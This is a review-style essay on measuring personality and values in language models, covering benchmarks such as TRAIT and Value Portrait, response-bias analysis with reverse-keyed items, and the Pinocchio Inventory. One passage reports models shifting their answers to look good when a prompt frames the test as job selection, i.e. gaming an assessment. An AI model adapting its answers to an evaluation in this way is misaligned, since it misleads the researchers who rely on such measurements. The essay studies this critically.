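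*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses 104 real queries from two public collections of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum about personal conflicts and the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each, 520 in all. To determine what each reply measures, the researchers had 681 participants fill in short questionnaires about their values and personality and rate how similar the replies were to their own thoughts. Each reply received about 46 ratings. A reply counts as a sign of benevolence, for example, if people who scored higher on benevolence tended to rate it higher, with a rank correlation of at least .30. One query linked to agreeableness is about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend.

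The researchers had first asked GPT-4o for replies that expressed particular values, but only 11.25% of those replies had the intended link. That figure may be somewhat low, because 46 ratings are too few to detect weak links reliably. Still, the other two designs may have a similar problem, because they assign each answer a trait based on its author's intention and reviewers' judgment. Two psychology professionals sorted TRAIT's options into high and low with 97.5% accuracy on a sample of 200 items, which shows that the options are clear but not that outgoing people would choose the outgoing ones.

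### Refusals and consistency in TRAIT

Lee and colleagues compared TRAIT with the questionnaires it came from and with Anthropic-Eval, a set of 8,000 yes/no self-report items written by a language model. The table gives averages for eight models from 2024 or earlier, most of them small, such as Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. The three columns on changed answers show how often a model's answer changed with different instructions, a different order of options or a paraphrase.

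| | Refused, open question | Refused, multiple choice | Changed: instructions | Changed: order | Changed: paraphrase | Score moved as prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 | 53.9% | 30.8% | 37.2% | 62.0% | 22.9% | 45.0% |
| Anthropic-Eval, Big Five | 41.7% | 17.4% | 27.2% | 36.7% | 27.1% | 62.5% |
| TRAIT, Big Five | 3.1% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 33.5% | 24.5% | 77.5% |
| SD-3 | 45.7% | 27.7% | 54.7% | 66.5% | 27.3% | 33.3% |
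| TRAIT, Dark Triad | 3.3% | 0.0% | 28.1% | 28.2% | 16.8% | 83.3% |

The scenarios nearly eliminated refusals, presumably because a model can give advice about a walk without claiming to have a personality. It is less clear that they made answers more consistent. Anthropic-Eval uses ordinary self-report items, yet its Big Five answers changed about as often as TRAIT's (30.3% and 29.8% on average). Much of the improvement over the BFI-44 may therefore come from giving models a simpler choice. Even in TRAIT, reversing the order of the options changed a third of the Big Five answers.

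The last column shows how often a score moved in the right direction when the prompt told the model to be high or low in a trait. Lee and colleagues treat this as evidence of validity. But a model that understands what a scenario is testing will also do well on this measure, so the result is weak evidence of the model's tendencies without such a prompt.

Because each description has five scenarios, TRAIT can also show how much a choice depends on the situation. For agreeableness, the five answers split three to two for 51.9% of descriptions, compared with the 62.5% expected from coin tosses. For narcissism, all five answers matched for 61.2% of descriptions. Lee and colleagues point out that people also behave differently in different situations, so a model can have a real tendency that does not show in a single scenario.

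Scenarios also don't stop models from adapting to an assessment. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) gave TRAIT's Dark Triad scenarios to seven newer models, including Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. In the baseline prompt, they promised the models that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. When the prompt instead described selection for a job at a psychological treatment centre, without saying how to answer, most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism fell. An instruction to project "a ruthless strategic profile" raised both scores by more than 70 percentage points in most models.

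The effect of the explicit instruction may only show that models follow instructions. The job prompt is more informative, because the models had to infer what the assessor wanted and which answers would provide it. But that prompt identified the task as a psychological assessment, so the result doesn't show that models recognise a TRAIT scenario as a test without being told.

### Self-ratings and recommendations

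Taubenfeld and colleagues tested 25 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and sampled 20 replies to each dilemma. For comparison, they asked ten people per dilemma which action was preferable, drawing from a pool of 550 raters, mostly in the United States and United Kingdom.

The models also rated their agreement with the statements about advice. The researchers compared these ratings with the models' recommendations only on dilemmas where fewer than 70% of people agreed. When almost everyone agrees, a mismatch between the two may only mean that the case has an obvious answer. For example, a model that generally recommends seeing the other person's side may still be right not to do so when that person is causing harm.

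On the remaining dilemmas, self-ratings predicted recommendations poorly. All 25 models rated themselves below 4 on a seven-point scale of impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it in their advice. Within individual models, stronger agreement with a statement did not reliably go with more advice that matched it, and for several traits it tended to go with less. Self-ratings predicted recommendations even less well when the researchers included all the dilemmas.

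The result for impulsiveness is less striking than it sounds, because a rating of 4 and a 50% share of choices are not equivalent, even though both are midpoints. The share depends on how attractive the writer made each action. On these dilemmas, the human share is between 30% and 70% by definition, so people who consider themselves cautious would also often favour the impulsive action. Taubenfeld and colleagues report no questionnaire scores for the raters, so it is unclear how well people's self-ratings predict their choices on the same dilemmas.

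The comparisons between models and between statements don't depend on matching the midpoints, so they are better evidence. But they only work if the models differ, and the models gave very similar advice. Where people were evenly divided, a model's 20 replies still agreed more than 91% of the time on average. Single replies from ten models of different families agreed at least 83% of the time. If the models hardly differ in what they recommend, it would be hard to predict their order even from accurate self-ratings.

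A model that reliably recommends the same action has a stable tendency in at least a narrow sense, since giving advice is part of an assistant's job. But when models from different companies recommend the same actions on questions that divide people, they may have learned a common idea of what good advice sounds like. The tendency would still be real, but it would reveal little about how the models differ.

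The models also had to choose between two options. In early trials without this requirement, most of them often said that both were possible. The results therefore describe what a model recommends to a user who insists on a clear answer. The test does not measure a model's habit of hedging, which could be as stable as its choices.

### Scoring replies by their probability

Value Portrait originally kept a form of self-report. Han and colleagues asked 44 models to rate, on a six-point scale, how similar each reply was to their own thoughts. Cronbach's alpha ranged from .76 for tradition to .96 for power. But alpha rises with the number of items, and power has 64 replies, so an average correlation of only .27 between them is enough to produce an alpha of .96.

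*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* uses the same replies without asking for a rating. The researchers give a model the query, followed by one of the fixed replies, and add up the log probabilities of the reply's tokens, as LogProber does for a question. The total is log P(r | s), where r is the reply and s the scenario. The score for a value or trait c is then:

score(c) = (1/|S_c|) Σₛ (1/|R_c,s|) Σᵣ log P(r | s)

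S_c is the set of scenarios that have at least one reply linked to c, and R_c,s is the set of those replies in scenario s. Suppose one scenario has two replies linked to benevolence, with log-probabilities of −150 and −170, and another has one such reply, at −140. The first scenario's average is −160, and the score for benevolence is the average of −160 and −140, which is −150. Values with scores closer to zero rank higher in the model's profile.

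The researchers compared these rankings with the rankings from questionnaires in eight open models.

| Average rank correlation | Values | Big Five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | .74 | .77 |
| Scenarios and long questionnaire | .31 | .26 |
| Scenarios and short questionnaire | .28 | .11 |

Two questionnaires on the same constructs agreed much better with each other than with the scenarios (p = .004 for values and .016 for traits). Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the short questionnaires largely reuse the items of the long ones and have the same response format. Results also varied widely between models. The correlation between the scenarios and the BFI-44 was .90 for Qwen3-235B and −.50 for Gemma3-27B, but each figure comes from ranking just five traits.

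The consistency within constructs also disappeared. The value behind a reply explained about 3.8% of the variation in the scenario scores, compared with 4.0% for randomly assigned values and 53% on the PVQ-40. Models may answer questionnaires consistently because they recognise the constructs, which they could rarely do for the scenarios. But the scenarios could also be a poor measure of values, so the researchers looked for evidence that they work for people.

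### The check on people

The Value Portrait data include questionnaire scores for 559 people and the 24,320 ratings they gave to replies. The researchers divided these people into five groups. They used four groups to work out which replies went with which values and traits, then tested those links on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group.

People in the test group gave higher ratings to replies that matched their own questionnaire profiles, for both values and traits (p = .001). Scenario ratings and questionnaire answers are therefore related in people, which gives some reason to expect a link in models too. But the link in people is very weak, with partial correlations of .060 for values and .034 for traits. A matching profile explained about 0.4% of the remaining variation in individual ratings for values and 0.1% for traits.

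Many of the original links between replies and constructs may be due to chance. With about 46 ratings, a reply unrelated to a value would still reach a correlation of .30 with it about 2% of the time. Across 520 replies and ten values, roughly 110 of the 286 links in the data set could therefore be false. For the five traits, about 55 of the 228 links could be false.

A link that is weak for single ratings can become clear when many replies are combined. But most participants rated only eight scenarios, too few to give each person a scenario profile. We therefore don't know what rank correlation a typical person would have, or whether the models' .31 is low by human standards. People's average ratings were more consistent than chance within values but not within traits, so the lack of consistency in the models' scores is more meaningful for values.

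### Whether the probability of a fixed reply measures behaviour

Scoring by probability avoids asking a model about itself, but GPT-4o wrote the replies, and its wording affects the score. Each additional token lowers a reply's total probability, which puts longer replies at a disadvantage. Benevolence had the highest score in seven of the eight models, which could mean that they favour benevolent replies or just that those replies are shorter. When the researchers used the average per token instead, the correlation with the PVQ-40 fell from .31 to −.04, and that with the BFI-44 from .26 to .17. The scenarios still agreed with the questionnaires less than the questionnaires agreed with each other, but the size of the agreement depends on how one treats length.

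The formula also compares replies to different queries. It averages benevolence and power separately, each over the scenarios in which it occurs, and some queries have more predictable answers than others. Comparing each reply with the other four replies to the same query would remove these differences in predictability.

To check whether the fixed replies resemble what the models would write, the researchers sampled ten replies from each model for every query and ranked them by probability together with the five fixed ones. The most probable fixed reply had a median rank of 4 out of 15. For both Gemma models the median was 11, which means that for at least half the queries, all ten of the model's own replies were more probable than any fixed one. Four other models had a median of 1, which might be because the fixed replies were a good match or only because the models' own replies were longer.

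The scores reflect something systematic. The same values tended to rise or fall between the base and instruction-tuned versions in all four pairs of models. The average similarity between these patterns of change was .78, where 1 would mean identical patterns and 0 no relation. The changes had almost no relation to those on the PVQ-40 (−.10). Instruction tuning may have changed which values the models express, or may have changed their preferred style in a way that favoured some replies.

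The researchers place their method between a questionnaire and free writing. A low score shows that a model is unlikely to produce a particular text, but the model might express the same value in other words. Taubenfeld and colleagues' method allows for this because the result depends only on the recommended action, not the wording. A second model has to interpret the replies, but its interpretations matched the researchers' own on all 100 replies they checked.

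### What is new in each design and what carries over

| | Wording | Situation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIT | New, by GPT-4 | New, from a commonsense database | Choice of four options |
| Situational judgement tests | New, by Gemini 3 | New | Short free reply with a forced choice |
| Value Portrait | Public queries, new replies by GPT-4o | Already public | Self-rating, or probability of a fixed reply |

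None of the three designs repeats a questionnaire item, so reciting the BFI-44 would not help a model to answer, but knowledge of the constructs still could. Lee and colleagues trained a small model to name the trait behind TRAIT's scenarios and answers. It then named the right trait for 65% of the items on an unfamiliar 120-item questionnaire, compared with 20% for guessing and 55% for GPT-4 without examples. They present this as a sign of quality, and it does suggest that the scenarios reflect the intended traits. It also suggests that the scenarios contain many of the same cues as ordinary questionnaire items. A model that has learned which traits an assistant should show could use those cues to choose its answers.

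A different weakness of Value Portrait's queries is that a model may have learned usual answers to them in training, even though GPT-4o's replies were new. ShareGPT, one of the two collections of chatbot conversations, has been used to train open chatbots, and the advice columns and forum posts appeared online with people's answers. Token probabilities for a query would not reveal whether a model had learned such an answer, as Yax and colleagues found with answer-only training.

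The model that writes the scenarios can also affect the results. GPT-4 wrote TRAIT and was one of the models that Lee and colleagues tested. Gemini 3 models wrote the dilemmas, interpreted the replies and took the test. A model might favour answers written in its own style, or share the assumptions of the model that wrote the scenarios about which choice is sensible. This matters most when the score depends on the exact wording of an answer, as it does in Value Portrait. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models were among the four that ranked GPT-4o's replies highest, but the other two were Qwen models, so a shared developer doesn't fully explain the ranking.

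To measure this influence, researchers could have two unrelated models write scenarios from the same statements and then test both models on both sets. If each model scored as more agreeable on its own scenarios, part of the score would depend on which model wrote them. They would also need to keep some scenarios private. TRAIT has been public since 2024, so the newer models that Popa and colleagues tested could have trained on it.

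## Separating attitude from response bias with reverse-keyed items

New wording and new scenarios make it harder for a model to repeat a memorised answer, but a model that favours one end of the scale will still do so on items it has never seen. Its answers can then be stable and consistent with one another without coming from memory or an attitude. Researchers can detect this habit by comparing answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

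### The case that questionnaires work on models

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) made a detailed case for using questionnaires on models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the BFI-44, along with 11 tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity. They concluded that some models' personality scores were reliable and valid "under specific prompting configurations", and that the evidence was stronger for larger models and for instruction-tuned ones. They reached the same conclusion in the peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

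Measures such as Cronbach's alpha require many respondents whose answers differ. Serapio-García and colleagues simulated these respondents by putting a short biography before each item, such as a few sentences about someone who keeps an aquarium. They combined fifty biographies with five ways of introducing the item and five ways of presenting the options, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. For the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM 62B, reliability averaged in the mid to high .90s, while alphas for the base model of the same size ranged from −.55 to .67. In the best models, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, scores on the two personality questionnaires correlated at .90 on average.

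Response bias is unlikely to explain the high alphas. Between 40% and 60% of the IPIP-NEO items for each trait are reverse-keyed, so a preference for high numbers would make scores on the forward and reverse items diverge, which would lower alpha. The models were probably responding to what the items meant. But the respondents differed only in their biographies and in the format of the prompt, so the result shows that a model can play many characters consistently, not what it is like without an assigned character or whether two models differ.

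The study's test of behaviour has the same limitation. Questionnaire scores had an average correlation of .67 with the personality expressed in social media posts that the models wrote, compared with .38 in earlier research on people. However, the prompts for both tasks specified a trait and how strongly to show it, so a model that followed this instruction both times would produce the correlation.

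### Preferences for an option label

Research on survey questions had already found that a model's answer can depend heavily on how the options are labelled. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions are about facts such as a person's sex, income and health insurance. The researchers rearranged the answers while keeping the labels A, B, C and so on in alphabetical order. They then calculated each model's A-bias:

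A-bias = P("A") − 1/k

Here P("A") is the average probability that the model chooses the option labelled A, and k is the number of options. Each answer appears under A equally often across all the arrangements, so a model that chooses only by content will choose A in 1/k of cases and have an A-bias of 0. A model that always chooses A on a question with two options has an A-bias of 0.5.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found substantial A-bias in all the models, with the strongest bias in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. With GPT-2, reversing the two answers to the question about sex could change the apparent population from male to female. Averaged over the answer orders, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more, but even GPT-4's were closer to the census figures than to an even split on only 6 of the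 25 questions.

An even split is a reasonable answer to these questions, since a language model has no sex or income to report. The study is therefore better evidence of how much a label can affect an apparent answer than of whether models have attitudes.

### Estimating trait and bias separately

On a rating scale, reverse-keyed items do the same job as rearranged options. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison using a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, found that models often agreed with opposite statements about themselves. After the researchers flipped the answers to reverse-keyed items, the two kinds of items should have had similar averages, but forward-keyed items averaged 0.6 points higher for GPT-4 and 1.5 points higher for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. In a sample of about a million people, the average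 difference was close to zero.

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) extended the comparison to 56 models, 46 open and 10 proprietary. They used 29 scales and tasks, of which five came from the IPIP-NEO, one for each trait, and 24 from a set of risk-taking tests. Some of the risk tests are questionnaires and others are choices between gambles, where the risky option can appear as A or B. They compared the models with existing data from 20,993 people on personality and 1,507 on risk-taking.

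They assume that each answer has three components, a trait, a bias and noise:

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is respondent i's answer to item j, and m is the midpoint of the scale. The key kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The term θᵢ is the trait, bᵢ is the bias, and εᵢⱼ is noise. A positive bias moves every answer up the scale, regardless of the item's content.

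Noise largely cancels out when one averages over many items. The average answer to the forward-keyed items (F) and the average answer to the reverse-keyed items (R, before flipping) are then:

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. Rearranging the results gives an estimate of each:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

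Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the difference is 0.2, so the trait estimate is 3.2, slightly above the midpoint of 3. Half the sum is 4.0, which is 1.0 above the midpoint, so the bias is 1.0 and the model tends to agree both that it is outgoing and that it is quiet.

The model would get an extraversion score of 4.2 on a questionnaire with only the forward-keyed items, and 6 − 3.8, or 2.2, on one with only the reverse-keyed items. A researcher could therefore make the same model look outgoing or reserved by choosing which items to include. The gap between the two scores is twice the bias, so the gaps of 0.6 to 1.5 points that Sühr and colleagues measured correspond to biases of 0.3 to 0.75 points.

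### What differs between models

The same two averages can show whether respondents differ mainly in the trait or mainly in bias. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with a high forward average will have a low reverse average, so the correlation between the averages will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, the two averages will rise and fall together. Provided that trait and bias are independent, the covariance is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait:

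Cov(F, R) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

| Correlation between forward and reverse averages | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 models | +.73 | +.64 | +.81 | +.61 | +.68 |
| 51 models, without constant responders | +.63 | +.57 | +.74 | +.55 | +.59 |
| People | −.73 | −.74 | −.75 | −.69 | −.82 |

The second row excludes five models that gave the same number for all 300 items. Their answers were extremely stable, but a model can answer this way without remembering the questionnaire or having an attitude to anything in it.

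Meyer and colleagues also express the correlation, ρ, as the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias:

bias share = σ_b² / (σ_θ² + σ_b²) = (1 + ρ)/2

The share is 81% to 90% in models and 9% to 16% in people. These figures are the correlations in another form, so they don't add independent evidence, but they are easier to interpret.

Trouble with negation doesn't seem to explain the result, because the correlations barely changed when the researchers left out reverse-keyed items that contained a negation. A general tendency to agree doesn't seem to explain it either, because some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones.

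Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also looked for a habit of agreeing by giving five models differently worded versions of the same questions about legal texts. Braun concluded that in English the models favour the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement, but the counts look more like a tendency to reject the suggested answer. When Llama-3.1-8B had to choose between two options, it chose the first 2,915 times out of 3,394. If it were consistent, it would have said "no" about 2,915 times when asked whether it disagreed with that option, but it did so only 1,390 times. All five models favoured the first option less often when asked whether it was right, or whether they disagreed with it, than when choosing between the two.

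### Why biased answers can look reliable

A shared bias can make a questionnaire look reliable. In the response model, a forward-keyed answer is the trait plus the bias, while a flipped reverse-keyed answer is the trait minus the bias. Bias therefore raises the correlation between two items with the same key and lowers it between two items with opposite keys. It follows that, on a long questionnaire where a proportion p of the items are reverse-keyed, the average correlation between items is roughly:

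[σ_θ² + (1 − 2p)²σ_b²] / (σ_θ² + σ_b² + σ_ε²)

Suppose bias accounts for 90% of the differences between models, the trait accounts for 10%, and there is no noise. The average correlation would be 1 with no reverse-keyed items, about .33 with a quarter of the items reversed, and .10 with half reversed, even though the models would be equally biased in all three cases.

Meyer and colleagues found this kind of decline across their 29 scales and tasks. The correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation between items was −.95 in models and −.41 in people. When all or nearly all items were forward-keyed, the models' alphas were between .85 and .96, which researchers would normally take as good evidence of a common trait. On balanced scales and tasks, the models' average correlation between items was near zero, and one task had an alpha of −.52. People still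 answered the balanced ones with clear consistency, so the items can measure something.

The result held in ten prompting conditions, with correlations from −.83 to −.95. The conditions differed in whether earlier items stayed in the prompt, whether the researchers used the model's written answer or its probabilities, and whether they reversed the response scale. A high alpha on newly written items, such as the one Contreras reports, is likewise hard to interpret unless we know how many of the items are reverse-keyed.

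Bias was about 1.7 times as large on the risk tests as on the personality questionnaire. Meyer and colleagues suggest that training data contain more about personality tests and how people answer them than about risk tests. If so, familiarity with a questionnaire could make a model's answers look more like the expression of a trait. But the gap could have other causes, since choosing between gambles is a different task from rating a statement.

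### How far the result goes

A bias share of 90% means that bias accounts for 90% of the variance between models, not 90% of each model's answer. The share can be high because the models are very similar in the trait. Suppose the standard deviation of the bias is 0.3 points in both models and people, but that of the trait is 0.1 in models and 0.9 in people. Bias then accounts for 90% of the variance between models and 10% of the variance between people, although it varies by the same amount in both groups.

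Developers train assistants towards similar goals. If every model were reliably forgiving as a result, that would be a real tendency, but it would contribute nothing to the differences between them. The study is strong evidence against ranking models by their questionnaire scores, but weaker evidence about whether any one model has stable attitudes.

Similarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because many of the biases are also large in absolute terms. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, with a typical bias that matched the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large for openness and extraversion. Ten proprietary models were too few to estimate their bias share confidently. Among the open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the relation was not statistically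 significant for any trait.

Meyer and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so each model gave its most probable answer to each item. A model that gave 4 a slightly higher probability than 3 would therefore answer the same way as one that put all its probability on 4. The researchers think sampling would have made little difference, and the decline in consistency also appeared when they used the models' probabilities. But the main estimates of trait and bias use only one answer per item, so they don't reflect how strongly a model favored that answer.

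The response model is also a simplification. A language model that answers 3 to every item gets a bias of zero and a midpoint trait score, so it looks like an unbiased respondent with a moderate personality. In one of the gambling tasks, the position of the risky option changed with whether the gamble involved gains or losses, so a respondent who took risks only to avoid losses could appear to prefer one position.

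Finally, the trait estimate doesn't necessarily measure an attitude. Reverse-keyed items remove the effect of a preference for high numbers, but the trait score would still reflect socially approved answers like those Salecha and colleagues found.

### Profiles that identify a model

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Sha, Tao and colleagues, September 2026) seems at first to contradict Meyer and colleagues. The researchers gave nine models seven questionnaires on personality, morality and social attitudes. Each model answered all 157 items five times in English and five times in Chinese, with every item in a separate request. The researchers trained classifiers on four of the five rounds to identify which model had given the answers, then tested them on the remaining round. The classifiers were right about 81% to 83% of the time, compared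 with 11% for guessing. When they were trained on one language and tested on the other, the best results were 78% and 73%.

The models clearly have reproducible profiles, but a reproducible response bias would also help identify them. A model that answered 4 to every item would be easy to recognise, and its answers would be the same in Chinese. Meyer and colleagues found that the direction and size of a model's bias were fairly stable within a questionnaire. Sha and colleagues did not compare forward-keyed with reverse-keyed answers, so we can't tell from their results how much of each profile comes from bias.

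Bias can't explain all of the results. Most of the models scored high on fairness and concern for others and low on dominance, moral disengagement and cruelty. A preference for high numbers would tend to raise agreement with kind and cruel statements alike, so the models must have responded to the content. But because most of the models shared this pattern, the pattern would add little to the differences between models that Meyer and colleagues analysed. Both results could be correct if models give similar answers because of the content and differ from one another mostly because of bias. The shared pattern might still be a set of approved answers.

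The two studies also treated unsuitable items differently. Meyer and colleagues required an answer from the scale, while Sha and colleagues told models to reply "N/A" if an item had no stable equivalent for an AI. After up to five attempts, 13.3% of the items still had no usable answer. The rate ranged from 1.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and was high for items about extraversion and emotional stability. Some of these were refusals or badly formatted replies. But if a model has nothing to report about enjoying parties and must still choose a number, its answer may come from a preference for one end of the scale, much as pressure to answer produced opinions about fictitious laws. Such forced answers could account for part of the bias that Meyer and colleagues measured.

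Better evidence of differences between models comes from Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, who tried to remove bias before looking for them. Ten open models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how concrete a word is or how strongly it suggests a gender, five times each. The researchers split each rating into five components:

rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise

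The word component is what the models' ratings of a word have in common, and the model component is a model's general tendency to rate high or low. The fourth component is a model's own reaction to a particular word, beyond both of these. It accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for its association with a gender. A model's reactions on one scale were easier to predict from its own reactions on the other scales than from other models' reactions.

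These differences are more specific than a general preference for high numbers, but they may still include other response habits. A model that uses the ends of the scale more than other models do will give higher ratings to words that usually rate high and lower ratings to words that usually rate low, and the analysis would count this as a reaction to particular words. Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether the differences predict anything the models do.

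Reversing the response scale for half of the items would be an easy way to test both sets of results. Reversing it for all of them doesn't help, because the bias still shifts every item in the same direction. With half reversed, a preference for high numbers would raise scores on one half and lower them on the other, even on a questionnaire without reverse-keyed items. Meyer and colleagues propose this method but have not tested it.

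## Three versions of one questionnaire with no shared wording

Balancing the direction of items helps reduce response bias, but a model could still be recalling sentences it has seen. Researchers can test for this by writing several versions of a questionnaire that measure the same thing in different words. If models that score high on one version also score high on the others, memory of particular sentences is unlikely to explain the agreement. The *Pinocchio Inventory (PI-48)*, by Plisiecki and colleagues (2026), resulted from a comparison of three such versions.

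### From 45 questionnaires to two scales

The Inventory grew out of a broader study. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 human questionnaires, with each item in a separate request. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in these scores. Scores on questionnaires about empathy, mindfulness and the need for clear answers varied along this dimension, although these questionnaires measure quite different things in people.

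They called it the Pinocchio dimension and linked it to how readily a model claims to have experiences. Ratings by three psychology students, who didn't know the hypothesis, supported this only in part. Items about inner life tended to follow the dimension (standardised coefficient of .23), but social desirability had a stronger link to it (−.41). Together, the six properties the students rated explained 22.1% of the differences between items.

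A reanalysis of the same answers split the dimension in two, and the Inventory has a 24-item scale for each part. The distress scale covers overwhelming emotions, tension and shame, along with laziness, a wish for power and a few contentious opinions. The researchers think these belong together because post-training discourages assistants from claiming any of them. The warmth scale covers enjoying company, getting absorbed in a story, inner dialogue and a sense of meaning.

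On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro both scored .09 for distress, but Gemini scored .86 for warmth and GPT scored .48, so a model that denies distress doesn't necessarily claim warmth. The researchers explain this with a two-process theory, in which post-training gives the assistant a pleasant inner life to describe and a separate process suppresses claims to experiences that developers consider unsafe.

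### The same facet in three forms

Each scale is made up of facets, such as bodily tension or meaning in life, and every item exists in three forms. The first is a published item, for example "It doesn't take much to evoke a happy response in me". The second is a paraphrase, "Even little things can make me happy". The third is a new item based only on the definition of the facet, "I often catch myself smiling for no particular reason".

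Memorising a published item with a typical answer would not directly help a model answer the third form. Short statements about feelings are common, so some of the new items may have close copies online, but most probably don't.

Similar scores on the three forms aren't enough to show a stable attitude, because a model that agrees with every item would also produce them. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a test that deals with this problem. Different measures of the same trait should correlate strongly (convergence), and measures of different traits should correlate weakly even if they share a format (discrimination).

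In July 2026 the researchers gave all three forms to the 41 models from the earlier study that were still available. Across forms, scores on the same scale correlated at .84, compared with .27 for scores on different scales. Squaring these correlations gives the proportion of variation the scores share, about 71% for the same scale and 7% for different scales.

Noise limits how high such correlations can go. The scales' alphas ranged from .82 to .94. Dividing the observed correlation of .84 by a typical alpha of .88 gives an estimate of about .95 for the correlation without noise, so the forms put the models in nearly the same order.

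The alphas alone are weak evidence of a common trait. Only four of the 24 items on each scale are reverse-keyed, and Meyer and colleagues found that response bias can produce similar alphas when few items are reversed. The low correlation across scales is stronger evidence. Both scales have the same share of reverse-keyed items, so a tendency to agree would raise scores on both. If models differed only in that tendency, the two correlations would be about equal.

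If each score combines a shared bias with a tendency specific to its scale, and the two tendencies are unrelated, the bias would contribute about .27 of the .84. It could contribute more if models that claim distress really are less inclined to claim warmth, because the bias would then be offsetting a negative correlation between the two tendencies.

### What changed with the wording and what didn't

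One result from the earlier study failed the same test. Plisiecki and colleagues had calculated a ratio for each item:

ratio = variance between models under a neutral prompt / variance between models answering as a typical person

A high ratio means that models disagree more on an item when the prompt doesn't tell them to answer as a person. When the researchers measured the ratios again, the old and new values correlated at .54 with the same wording, .39 with the paraphrases, and .11 with the new items. The ratio seems to depend mostly on the particular sentence, so it is a poor guide to which facets divide models most. The .84 is more informative because the ratio did not carry over to the new items.

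Scale scores changed little over time. Scores from the published wording correlated at .93 with those from the original study, which the researchers date to about eight months earlier. Answers to single items were much noisier, with an average correlation of .56, but averaging over 24 items removes most of the noise.

This stability is less impressive than it would be in people, because a deployed model stays the same unless its developer updates it. The interval must also have been shorter for some models. One of the 41, "mistral-small-2603", was about four months old at the retest if the number gives the year and month, as is usual for Mistral.

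Changing the instructions affected scores more than changing the items did. The neutral prompt didn't specify who should answer, while another instructed models to answer as themselves, using whatever in their own functioning comes closest to the human experience. Scores under the two prompts correlated at only .60 for distress and .43 for warmth. A model's profile can stay stable when every item is reworded and still depend heavily on how the prompt describes the respondent.

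### Answering as a typical person

The researchers also asked the models to answer as a typical person would. The gap is the average agreement with forward-keyed distress items under this prompt minus the average under the neutral prompt. In the original data, the 12 models with the lowest distress scores averaged .07 agreement under the neutral prompt and .41 as a typical person, across 226 distress items. The 12 models with the highest scores averaged .54 and .55.

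The first group's low scores can't come from a fixed preference for low numbers, because the same models gave higher numbers to the same items when answering as a person. The researchers conclude that these models know the human answer and withhold it when answering as themselves. But a model that answered accurately could produce the same gap, because "My heart pounds or races" is sometimes true of people and never true of a language model.

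The researchers also report that models with lower distress scores have larger gaps, with correlations of −.84 to −.94 across the three forms. These correlations add little, because the gap is calculated by subtracting answers that make up most of the distress score. Scores as a typical person varied 40% as much between models as neutral scores did. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, the expected correlation between the neutral score and the gap would still be about −1/√(1 + 0.4²), or −.93.

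Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, provide independent evidence that training affects claims about models and people differently. In three small models, they removed a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing harmful requests, then asked the models to what extent various things have minds. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating for the model itself rose from 2.17 to 4.77. The change in the rating for humans, from 7.00 to 7.57, was not significant.

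However, the rating for chatbots in general rose from 2.41 to 4.39, almost as much as the rating for the model itself, and the ratings for animals and technology rose too. Safety training may have changed how the models describe non-human things in general, without teaching them a special rule about themselves. The Inventory can't separate these possibilities because it compares the model only with a person.

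### Base models and the assistants made from them

For the final version of the Inventory, the researchers chose the best-performing wording of each item, which gave them 29 paraphrases, 12 published items and seven new ones. They gave it to 206 open models from 11 organisations and could compare a base model with its post-trained version in 67 cases. The table shows medians, with the 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets, for all the base models and released assistants with enough valid answers.

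| | Base models | Released assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | .43 (.27 to .58) | .48 (.34 to .59) |
| Warmth | .47 (.28 to .58) | .66 (.56 to .75) |
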